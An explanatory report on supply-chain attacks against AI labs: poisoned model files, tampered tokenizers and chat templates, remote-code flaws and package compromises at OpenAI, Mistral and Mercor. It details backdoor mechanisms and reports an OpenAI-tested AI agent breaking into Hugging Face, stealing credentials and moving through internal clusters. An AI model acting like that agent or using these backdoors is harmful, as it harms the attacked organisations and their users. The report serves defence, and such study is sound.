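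Google responded to Unit 42's February 2025 report by scanning daily for models with missing owners and preventing customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote when it published its findings that the risk remained. Zhao and colleagues had already mentioned the reuse of abandoned names in 2024.

Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to a commit, which is one exact version of its repository. A stranger's new repository wouldn't contain that commit, so the download should fail. Unit 42 also recommends keeping copies of important models in storage the organisation controls.

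Attackers can also pick a name that resembles a trusted one. Academic researchers compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. Of these, 10.4%, or about 164, showed suspicious and harmful characteristics. The same team found 302 look-alike organisation names among 127,011 and judged 4.8% of them, about 14, to be explicitly malicious.

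Model names are a weak sign of an attack because people often change them slightly for good reasons. Someone who fine-tunes or compresses a model usually keeps most of the original name and adds a few characters. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that this is a normal naming convention for models, whereas a small change to a package name often signals an attack. Checks designed for PyPI or npm would therefore miss some impostors on a model hub. The fake privacy filter used exactly the same model name as OpenAI's, under a different account name.

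### What do labs download?

A frontier lab that trains a model from scratch has little reason to load a stranger's weights in its main training run. But its researchers are likely to download other models to compare with their own, to filter training data or to grade answers in an evaluation. They may do this on a laptop or a small research server, often with credentials that also work on other systems.

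The big language models that labs compare themselves with are relatively safe to load. Kellas and colleagues noted that Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors, although some fine-tuned versions included an extra pickle file of training settings. Pickle also seems to be getting less common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created after June 2025. The second figure leaves out older repositories, where pickle models are still around.

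Small, specialised models are more of a concern, and data-filtering jobs often need them. Flair, a library for analysing text, has a popular model that finds the names of people and places, which could help remove personal information from training data. The model is a pickle file, and Flair turns off PyTorch's restricted mode to load it. Hugging Face's scanner warned about the file. Kellas and colleagues concluded that it was harmless, but only after reading its operations and Flair's source code. A researcher in a hurry probably wouldn't do that for every model.

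OpenAI's real Privacy Filter does a similar job, so the fake one could have appealed to people who prepare training data. The fake filter's malware failed on Linux, which most training clusters run, but on a researcher's Windows laptop it could have stolen login cookies that let an attacker into work accounts without a password or second authentication step.

A company can reduce this risk by giving its staff an internal copy of the hub. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, made a copy of Hugging Face, and Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner on it. For a lab, the main benefit would be control over exactly which files its researchers load, since the scanners still miss some malicious ones.

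## Can tokenizers, configuration files and data loaders let an attacker in?

A model on Hugging Face is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it has a tokenizer file, a configuration file describing the model's architecture, and often a template for formatting conversations. Datasets can come with configuration files too. These files carry two different risks, even though most are plain text and people tend to treat them as harmless settings.

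An attacker can use a malicious file in two ways. The file can make the program that reads it run hostile code, as a pickle file can, or it can change what the model reads or writes without running any hostile code. Isolating the program limits the damage from hostile code, but it doesn't stop a tokenizer file from swapping one word for another, because the program is working as its developers intended.

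### Altered tokenizer files

A tokenizer consists of a code library and a vocabulary. Companies maintain the main libraries (OpenAI's tiktoken, Hugging Face's tokenizers and Google's SentencePiece). A malicious release of one would be an ordinary package compromise, like the one that hit Lightning. None of the seven package attacks described earlier involved a tokenizer library, though that list may well be incomplete. A successful attack could spread quickly, since ControlPlane, a security consultancy, counted 167 million downloads of Hugging Face's library in April 2026.

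A tokenizer's vocabulary is a data file, often called tokenizer.json, that pairs each chunk of text with a number. An attacker can alter this file without changing the library. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes a version of this attack that doesn't require retraining the model. It replaces the model's tokenizer with one that treats a few chosen words differently and handles everything else normally.

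NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives a simple example using BERT, an older language model. Its tokenizer turns a four-word instruction into these numbers, plus a marker at each end:

```
deny    all     unauthorized    users
9772    2035    24641           5198
```

The tokenizer file assigns the number 3499 to "allow". If someone edits the file so that "deny" also becomes 3499, the model receives "allow" when a user types "deny". The user still sees "deny", and so does anyone who reads a log that records only text. NVIDIA recommends logging the numbers as well.

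The attacker needs write access to the model's repository or to the folder where a machine keeps its downloaded copy. Because the stored copy can change later, NVIDIA advises checking the file both when it is first stored and when a program loads it.

The attack works because the model learned which number stands for which word from the original file. If a lab trained a new model from scratch with two words' numbers swapped, the model would learn the swapped numbering, and the change would do little harm as long as everyone kept using the same file. Labs are probably more exposed when they download a finished model to filter data or grade answers, or when someone alters the file after training.

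The tokenizer also turns the model's output back into text, so an altered tokenizer file can change that output after the model has generated it. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this for HiddenLayer with Microsoft's Phi-4 model. One small edit routed every web address the model wrote through the attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. A third added a malicious request each time the model used a tool, and in one demonstration this sent the machine's credentials to the attacker.

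Divyanshu reports that the attack works on models stored in three common formats: safetensors, ONNX and GGUF. It also survives fine-tuning, which normally doesn't change the vocabulary, so one altered file can affect every model that people build from it. The post gives no success rates, and the researchers controlled the whole set-up, but the mechanism is simple enough that it should work on most models.

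ControlPlane reports that HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for this kind of tampering. But a lab with a trusted copy of the file can check for it by comparing hashes.

A more elaborate attack targets people who combine models. Two models often have different vocabularies, so developers use tools that copy the missing entries from one model (the donor) into the other (the recipient). In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 65 pairs of models and planted an entry that rarely appeared in the donor's output but appeared often in the recipient's. They could target 13 different recipients with the same donor model by planting a different entry for each.

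This attack requires the attacker to edit a text file and add a row of numbers to the donor model's weights. Fine-tuning the combined model suppressed the planted entry mainly on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data. The danger is greater for small developers who assemble models from existing parts than for a lab that trains its own from scratch.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one long piece of text, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers and the developer's instructions. A short program called a chat template adds the markers. Developers usually write it in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates, and the template runs every time someone sends the model a message.

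A malicious chat template can run an attacker's code or add hidden instructions to a conversation. The package llama-cpp-python, which runs models on ordinary computers, used to process templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Developers can fix this kind of flaw by running templates in a sandbox, but a sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding a hidden instruction, because templates normally add text to conversations.

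Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works. They altered templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. They then tested 18 open models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions:

| Template | Phrase in the question? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
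| Original | No | About 90% correct |
| Original | Yes | Almost no change |
| Altered | No | Almost no change |
| Altered | Yes | About 15% correct |

The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, and most of the models did. The altered template had almost no effect without the phrase, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it. The results were similar in four programs for running models, as expected, since all four gave the model the same altered text.

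The results were more mixed when the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the hidden instruction succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and only 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space, so Fogel and colleagues don't think Qwen was safer by design.

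Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that the attack bypassed every defence they tried. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%. But that defence also made the model fail every ordinary task, so nobody would use it.

The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. They contained only normal template code, so a scanner looking for dangerous functions would not flag them. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which the template passes hidden instructions to the model without the user's knowledge.

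The attacker in Fogel and colleagues' study republishes someone else's model with a new template in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. The attack is plausible because developers often leave it to volunteers to make compressed GGUF versions of their models. A frontier lab can avoid much of the risk by downloading models from their original developers.

Checking templates also looks manageable. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A lab uses far fewer templates than that, so it could keep an approved copy of each and reject any template that doesn't match one.

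### Models that bring their own code

The Transformers library includes code for well-known model designs. A model with a new design may need its own Python files, which its developers put in the same repository as the weights. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. When the files run, they have the same access to the machine as the user.

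The user trusts whoever controls the repository, both now and at the next download. Someone who takes over a respected developer's account can replace the code, and programs that load the latest version will run it. Pinning the model to a commit prevents this, as well as attacks through abandoned account names.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs. Hugging Face alone has about 2.1 million models, so the share is probably around 2% or less. But models with new designs are the most likely to need custom code, and they are also the ones a lab's researchers are most likely to want to try. One of the study's examples is DeepSeek-R1.

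Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 discussions among developers and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves. Some of the confusion is understandable, since turning on the option often looks like another step in getting a model to load.

For a while, leaving the option off wasn't enough either. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in every version of Transformers before 5.3.0. An attacker could name another Hugging Face repository in an internal setting of a model's configuration file. When someone loaded the model in the normal way, Transformers downloaded code from that repository and ran it without any visible sign. Storing the weights in safetensors format didn't prevent this. Teams that had pinned an older version stayed vulnerable until they changed the pin.

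The official record is MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026). A lab can search its downloaded configuration files for the setting named in the title. The flaw scores 7.8 out of 10, which counts as "high", although the record's description uses the word "critical". The score is lower partly because the victim has to load the model, but that requirement offers little protection to a research team that loads new models every week.

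MITRE's record also includes a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation as of 26 May 2026, two days after the record came out. Underhill (2026) reports in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that researchers at the security company Pluto then published an analysis showing that the attack worked with `trust_remote_code` explicitly turned off. CISA's note is therefore decent evidence about the period before the flaw became widely known, but little evidence about the months since.

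### Harmless-looking parts that act together

In CVE-2026-4372, the configuration file contained no code and was dangerous only because of the repository it named. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a related problem, in which each of two files looks harmless on its own.

The first file is a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer. The second is a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper checks whether both files match what the attacker prepared. If they do, it changes the answer after the model has written it. Otherwise, it passes the answer on as normal. For comparison, Arif and colleagues tested clean files and versions with the trigger in only one file. The single-file versions worked too, but were easy to detect.

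The researchers tested 15 models, including some that take images, and used only harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. In the five models reported in most detail, the change succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. They then tried four defences separately: inspecting the settings file, scanning the wrapper, filtering prompts and outputs, and signing some of the files. The change still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time.

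Other changes had very different results:

| Change to the answer | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Adding a banner | 100% |
| Changing a disclaimer | 100% |
| Adding emphasis | 100% |
| Reordering recommendations | 17% |
| Reordering sources | 0.5% |

The two figures are low mostly because many answers to the test questions had no list of recommendations or sources to reorder. The model's accuracy usually changed very little. On one test of classifying reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, which is too small a drop to reveal the attack.

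There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. Testing 15 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism hardly depends on the model. The check also needs a secret key that isn't in either file, so a real attacker would need some way to get it onto the machine by the time the wrapper runs. Finally, the wrapper is a program, so someone who runs a stranger's wrapper has often already let that stranger run code.

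The study's most useful finding is that signing the weights and packages did not stop the attack when the wrapper and settings were unsigned, but signing the whole bundle did. The study covers finished applications, not training, but evaluation software is built similarly, with scripts that prepare each question and extract the model's answer, so the advice to sign the whole bundle applies there too.

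### Dataset loading scripts

Datasets come in many formats, and for years Hugging Face's datasets library let uploaders include a Python script that downloaded the files and arranged them into a table. Users could load almost any dataset with the same short command, but that command also ran the uploader's code on their machine. Zhao and colleagues' nine malicious dataset scripts worked this way.

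Hugging Face first made users opt in to these scripts with `trust_remote_code`, then removed support for them in version 4.0 of the library in 2025. The library now reads standard data files with its own code, so users no longer have to trust a separate program for each dataset. Standard files are also easier to preview and convert, because nobody has to run a stranger's script to see what a dataset contains.

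Some older benchmarks depended on loading scripts, so an evaluation team may still have reason to keep an older version of the library. Converting those benchmarks once, on an isolated machine, would be safer.

Removing scripts still leaves some data loaders unsafe, because they may follow instructions in a configuration file or a complicated data format. Hugging Face's own systems had this problem in July 2026.

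### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes user-uploaded datasets on servers called workers. Between 9 and 13 July, an intruder used malicious dataset files to break into one of these workers and then moved further into the company's systems. The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

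Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, described two ways of running code on the worker: a dataset loader that accepted remote code and a flaw in the processing of dataset configurations. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) repeated this description. After more investigation, Hugging Face corrected it on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reporting that only one of the two methods ran code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the corrected summary.

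The agent used the other method to read files on the worker. It uploaded data in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets in which a file can refer to another file for some of its contents. The uploaded data referred to files on the worker, and the loader followed the references and returned what it found, including the worker's source code and the secrets and tokens in its environment.

With this first method, the agent got credentials even though the loader ran no hostile code and no model received altered input, so the method doesn't fit neatly into either of the two risks. A lab that bans scripts and pickle therefore also has to check whether its data formats can refer to other files on the machine.

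The method that ran code used Jinja2, the template language also used in chat templates. The loader treated part of the dataset's configuration as a template, and the agent put code in that part. Once the code ran on the worker, the agent gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to reach several internal clusters.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that the agent first tried to make the loader fetch credentials from an internal cloud address. This failed because the loader allowed only approved web addresses, so the agent turned to files and code on the worker instead.

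Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. Most failed (Fortune, 2026). A human intruder might have given up after so many failures, or moved more carefully to avoid detection.

The only customer content the agent accessed was in five datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions for cybersecurity tests. It also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. SANS reports Hugging Face's position as being that no user data was taken, which is less precise than the company's own timeline.

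Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. This matters to AI labs because the agent had reached the systems where Hugging Face keeps its source code. A hostile release of the company's Transformers, tokenizers or datasets libraries could have reached a large share of the field within hours.

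These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, with help from outside specialists. They are fairly believable because the company had unusually detailed logs and published a correction that made its first account more precise. Elastic and the news reports mostly repeat Hugging Face's findings, so they don't independently confirm them.

An AI system that sorts through security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. The company then tried to analyse the agent's commands with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

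Hugging Face closed both routes into the worker, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to SANS, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, probably because much of the intrusion took place over a weekend.

According to Forkast, Hugging Face also stopped its processing jobs from reaching the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, and gave each cluster separate credentials for an internal service that had previously connected them. The separate credentials should make it harder for an attacker who breaks into one cluster to get into the others, even if the data loader has another flaw.

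## Have compromised packages reached frontier labs?

The intruder at Hugging Face got close to libraries that many AI labs install, but apparently did not tamper with them. Hostile code from other attackers ran in one of OpenAI's build jobs in March 2026 and reached devices belonging to OpenAI and Mistral employees in May. Attackers also broke into Mercor, a company that supplies training data to several labs. No public evidence shows that hostile package code has run on a cluster that trains frontier models.

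Axios and TanStack, the compromised packages that reached OpenAI, are JavaScript tools for building websites and apps and are unrelated to machine learning. A lab that checked only its training dependencies would have missed both.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing job

Programs use Axios to send web requests. It has over 300 million downloads a week, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios from the npm account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman.

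The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving Saayman, who described the deception on GitHub. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, cop ​ies much of his description. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. It had channels where people shared LinkedIn posts, and what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers.

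The attacker then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was a missing part of Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer. The attacker used it to get his npm credentials.

The attack on xz Utils took more than two years and depended on a tired maintainer agreeing to share control. Saayman never agreed to share control, and he doesn't seem to have neglected the project.

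The hostile versions of Axios brought in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which had first appeared on npm about 18 hours earlier. The main events on 31 March, in UTC, were:

- 00:21: the attacker publishes Axios 1.14.1
- About 01:00: the attacker publishes a second hostile version, 0.30.4, and outsiders start reporting the problem
- 01:38: another member of the project proposes marking both versions as unsafe and contacts npm
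- 03:15: npm removes the two versions
- 03:29: npm removes plain-crypto-js

The attacker used Saayman's account to delete the reports, much as the LiteLLM attackers had closed a report a week earlier. The second person on the project noticed the deletions and told other users. Npm still took more than an hour and a half to remove the releases.

Techzine attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. Datadog Security Labs judged with reasonable confidence that the attack was unrelated to TeamPCP's campaign against Trivy and LiteLLM. If so, two separate groups compromised software used by AI companies within about a week.

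While Axios 1.14.1 was on npm, one of OpenAI's automated jobs downloaded and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job helped sign the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and the Atlas browser. Signing uses a secret certificate to mark an app as coming from a particular developer, and Apple checks signed apps before release in a process called notarization. The job had access to the certificate and the notarization credentials, which an attacker could have used to make malware look like an official OpenAI app.

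OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. It based this on when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". The malware may have started before the certificate was in the job, but a remote access trojan can keep running, so the order of the steps alone wouldn't rule out theft. OpenAI didn't give the timings in its post, so outsiders can't easily check its conclusion.

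OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics company, replaced the certificate and checked everything that had been notarized with the old one. It found no unexpected software and no changes to the apps it had published. OpenAI gave Mac users until 8 May to update before it fully revoked the old certificate, because revoking it could stop users from downloading its older apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it blocked new notarizations with the old certificate, so macOS would reject a fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

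OpenAI named two causes. The job identified one of its ready-made steps by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact version. The job also had no required waiting period for new releases, so it accepted packages as soon as they came out.

It's unclear how much the floating tag mattered, because OpenAI didn't explain how the job came to fetch Axios. Even a pinned step can install the newest version of a package when it runs, unless a lockfile also pins that package's version. The missing delay clearly mattered, because waiting even one day to install new releases would have kept out version 1.14.1, which npm removed in under three hours.

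Anthropic's customers were also at risk that night. The Hacker News (2026) warned that anyone who installed or updated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, through npm during the attack might have received the malicious version of Axios. The warning isn't evidence that the attackers got into Anthropic's own systems.

### TanStack and two OpenAI employees

Six weeks later, on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that each package received two. Unit 42 found that all 84 came out within six minutes.

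SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, explains the attack, citing TanStack's own postmortem as the primary account:

1. TanStack had an automated job that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. The attacker proposed a change containing hostile code.
2. That code tampered with a cache of packages that the release job also used.
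3. When the release job next ran, it loaded the tampered files. The hostile code then took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The 2024 attack on Ultralytics had worked similarly. The short lifetime of TanStack's token didn't prevent the attack, since the attacker was already inside the job that received it. InfoQ (2026) reports a related concern that, with trusted publishing, one compromised job can get credentials for every package tied to its repository, which explains how the attacker could compromise 42 packages so quickly.

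The hostile releases also had valid provenance attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release job. Several reports said these met SLSA's Level 3, but SLSA corrected them because npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. Level 2 ties a package to its source repository and build system. Level 3 also requires that one build can't interfere with another or access the signing credentials. SLSA argues that a Level 3 build system would have prevented the attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but it admits that the valid attestations protected nobody.

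In TanStack's build system, a test caught a problem and both release runs failed, but by then the packages were already on npm. InfoQ notes that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers. SLSA argues that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

The malware was also a worm that used the credentials it stole to spread to more packages. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which also hit mistralai. Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious releases on npm by the end of the day, and it attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

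OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and accessed some of the internal code repositories they could open. OpenAI confirmed that the malware took "limited credential material" from the repositories, and found that it took no other information or code.

The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI didn't say whether these were among the stolen credentials. It called replacing them a precaution but described the signing keys as "impacted". Mac users had to update again, by 12 June, because OpenAI was replacing the certificate it had introduced after the Axios attack.

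OpenAI cut off the affected devices and accounts, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or got back into its systems. It didn't say what the stolen credentials gave access to, which matters more than how many there were, because a token for a training cluster could do far more damage than one for a test website.

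After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up work on several protections, including a delay before new releases can be installed and software that checks the provenance of new packages. It was introducing them in phases and hadn't reached these two devices. OpenAI said the missing settings would have prevented the download. The delay plausibly would have, since the malicious releases were brand new. The provenance check might not have helped, at least with TanStack's own packages, because their attestations were valid.

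OpenAI had identified the right fix but hadn't finished applying it 41 days after the compromised Axios release. That isn't unusually slow for a large company, but an attacker can get in through a single device that lacks the new settings.

### Mistral

Mistral, which trains its own large models, was a victim of the TanStack attack and briefly a source of further infections. In its security notice, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one affected developer device. The worm led to malicious versions of the company's public packages, including mistralai on PyPI.

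The malicious npm packages failed because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked, but only on Linux, where it searched for credentials. It was available for roughly three hours. Mistral found no impact on its wider infrastructure and closed the investigation on 14 May.

TeamPCP then offered to sell what it said were Mistral's internal files. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group claimed to have 450 repositories totaling about five gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It asked for $25,000 and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week.

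Mistral confirmed to reporters that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", which its security notice doesn't mention. But it said the affected data wasn't part of its core code, and that its research and testing environments were safe. The notice and the statement to reporters could both be true if the attackers used the developer's device to get into a system that stores code.

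TechRadar reported the theft of the 450 repositories as fact, but Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence had confirmed the files were genuine. The low price is slight evidence that the files weren't very valuable, though TeamPCP may have wanted a quick sale. If the description was accurate, the attackers copied training code, which is closer to training than anything OpenAI has reported losing.

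### Mercor

A lab can also lose secrets because of a package it never installed. Mercor hires experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

Around the start of April, Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM. It said it had acted quickly to contain the problem and brought in outside investigators. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

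Most of the alarming details come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's finding, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes".

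| | Mercor confirmed | Lapsus$ or news reports claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The LiteLLM attack affected it | TeamPCP may have worked with Lapsus$ |
| Amount taken | — | Hundreds of gigabytes, or up to four terabytes |
| Customers' secrets | — | Datasets and details of how labs train models may have leaked |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If they were genuine, the gang had some of Mercor's data, but a few samples can't confirm a total of four terabytes. Nolan noted that it wasn't clear how the gang got the data. Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the gang's claims, and it hasn't publicly explained how a compromised LiteLLM release led to a breach of the claimed size.

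The labs' main worry was that the breach might have exposed their training methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, wrote that it may have revealed how Mercor's customers choose and label their data. From a lab's instructions to its contractors, a competitor could learn, for example, which skills the lab is trying to improve and what it counts as a good answer.

Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, though it made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but hadn't paused its projects. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, Anthropic was reviewing its exposure, but The Next Web noted that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly. Google was reportedly assessing the breach as well. On 1 April, a woman in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor, alleging that it put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft.

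Mercor seems to have lost one large customer over the breach but suffered no lasting harm. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that Mercor had lost Meta but still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was seeking twice its October valuation.

### How close did the attacks get to training?

The table below ranks the places where hostile code could run, or that an attacker could reach, from furthest from training to closest. TanStack appears twice because the malware reached source code through employees' devices.

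| Place | Confirmed cases involving a hostile package |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Mercor, through LiteLLM |
| Employee device | Two devices at OpenAI and one at Mistral, through TanStack |
| Build system | OpenAI's Mac signing job, through Axios |
| Source code | OpenAI's internal repositories and a Mistral code system, through TanStack |
| Research cluster | None publicly known |
| Training run | None publicly known |

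The ranking is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI's signing job was in a build system, but it signed Mac apps, so tampering with it would have harmed users without changing a model. Mercor is at the top because it is outside the labs, but its whole business is making data that the labs train on. None of the reports on the breach mentions altered training data, but someone who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to change them.

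Source code is more worrying than its place in the middle of the table suggests. Repositories can contain credentials for other systems, as OpenAI found, so an attacker who can read one might find a way into a training cluster. An attacker who can change a repository might not need to break into the cluster, because clusters normally get their code from repositories. OpenAI reported unauthorized access and stolen credentials, but no changes to its code.

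In the best-known case of tampering with training at a large AI company, a ByteDance intern used insider access rather than a compromised package. The case shows that malicious code in a training job can do real damage, but not how easily an outsider could insert it.

GitHub, a major supplier to the software industry, also had a breach in May. TeamPCP offered GitHub's source code for sale, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company was investigating unauthorized access to its internal repositories. GitHub had no evidence at that point that the attackers had reached customers' repositories. Access to those could have exposed private code from many companies at once.

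### Why silence is weak evidence

OpenAI and Mistral have published the most detailed accounts of package attacks on AI labs, but they weren't necessarily hit more often than their competitors. In each of the main cases, outsiders could see some sign of the attack. OpenAI needed millions of people to update their Mac apps. The compromised Mistral packages were on public registries. Lapsus$ was advertising Mercor's data, and TeamPCP had put GitHub's code up for sale.

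A malicious package on a research cluster might leave no such trace. The lab could disconnect the affected machines, change its passwords and restart the job without asking its users to do anything. It might also have good reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to reveal how its cluster works.

The value of silence depends on how likely a lab would be to announce an incident. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hostile package ran on a lab's research cluster this year, and a 30% chance that the public would know about it if it had. If nothing has come out, the chance of an incident falls only to

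(0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 15%.

If the public would hear about 90% of such incidents, the absence of any report would lower the chance that one has happened to about 2%. The starting figures are illustrative, but the disclosure rate for research clusters is probably closer to 30% than 90%.

The aftermath of the March LiteLLM attack also suggests that few victims come forward. CPO Magazine names X Corp, Elon Musk's social media company, among the 2,500 or more organisations whose credentials the attack may have exposed, and ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* names the chip maker Nvidia. CloudSEK, the security company that made the estimate, stressed that being on the list doesn't prove a breach. X's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that X was breached, and even weaker evidence that xAI, the AI lab Musk founded, was.

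Some victims may not know they were compromised. TanStack learned of its own compromise from outsiders. CloudSEK couldn't link some of the leaked credentials to any organisation, which makes it harder to warn the owners. Build machines often exist for only a few minutes, so a lab without detailed logs may be unable to work out later what ran on them.

Attacks on developers have continued since October's malicious LiteLLM release. In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a campaign that put malicious code into thousands of projects. In 375 of them, the security company SafeDep found a Python program that fetched and ran further code. In December, The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) described eight malicious packages on PyPI. No lab appears to have reported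 being affected by either, but it is too early to conclude much from this about the December packages, since OpenAI took ten days to disclose the Axios incident.

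## Could a compromised package change what a model learns or how it scores?

Public accounts of the known attacks mostly describe stolen credentials, and none describes a change to a model's weights, training data or scores. The evidence that such a change is possible comes from academic experiments, mostly on models far smaller than those at frontier labs.

Most of the experiments try to plant a backdoor in a model, which makes it do what the attacker wants when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This differs from the backdoors in xz Utils and LiteLLM, which let an attacker into a machine. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor. An attacker could also sabotage a model by making it worse at everything, but that is much easier to notice.

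### Backdoors through training code

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. Anyone who can change how a program calculates the loss can change what the model learns.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tested an attack that changes only the loss calculation. They assumed the attacker knows the general task and the likely model designs but never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. The altered code made the model learn a second task alongside its real one.

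Their largest test used ResNet18, an image-recognition model, and about 1.3 million photos. The model's accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor. When a photo contained a small pattern of pixels, the backdoored model gave the attacker's chosen answer, "hen", 99% of the time. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model with 82 million weights, on judging whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy stayed at about 91% with the backdoor, but it called 98% of reviews containing a certain name positive, up from 53% without the backdoor.

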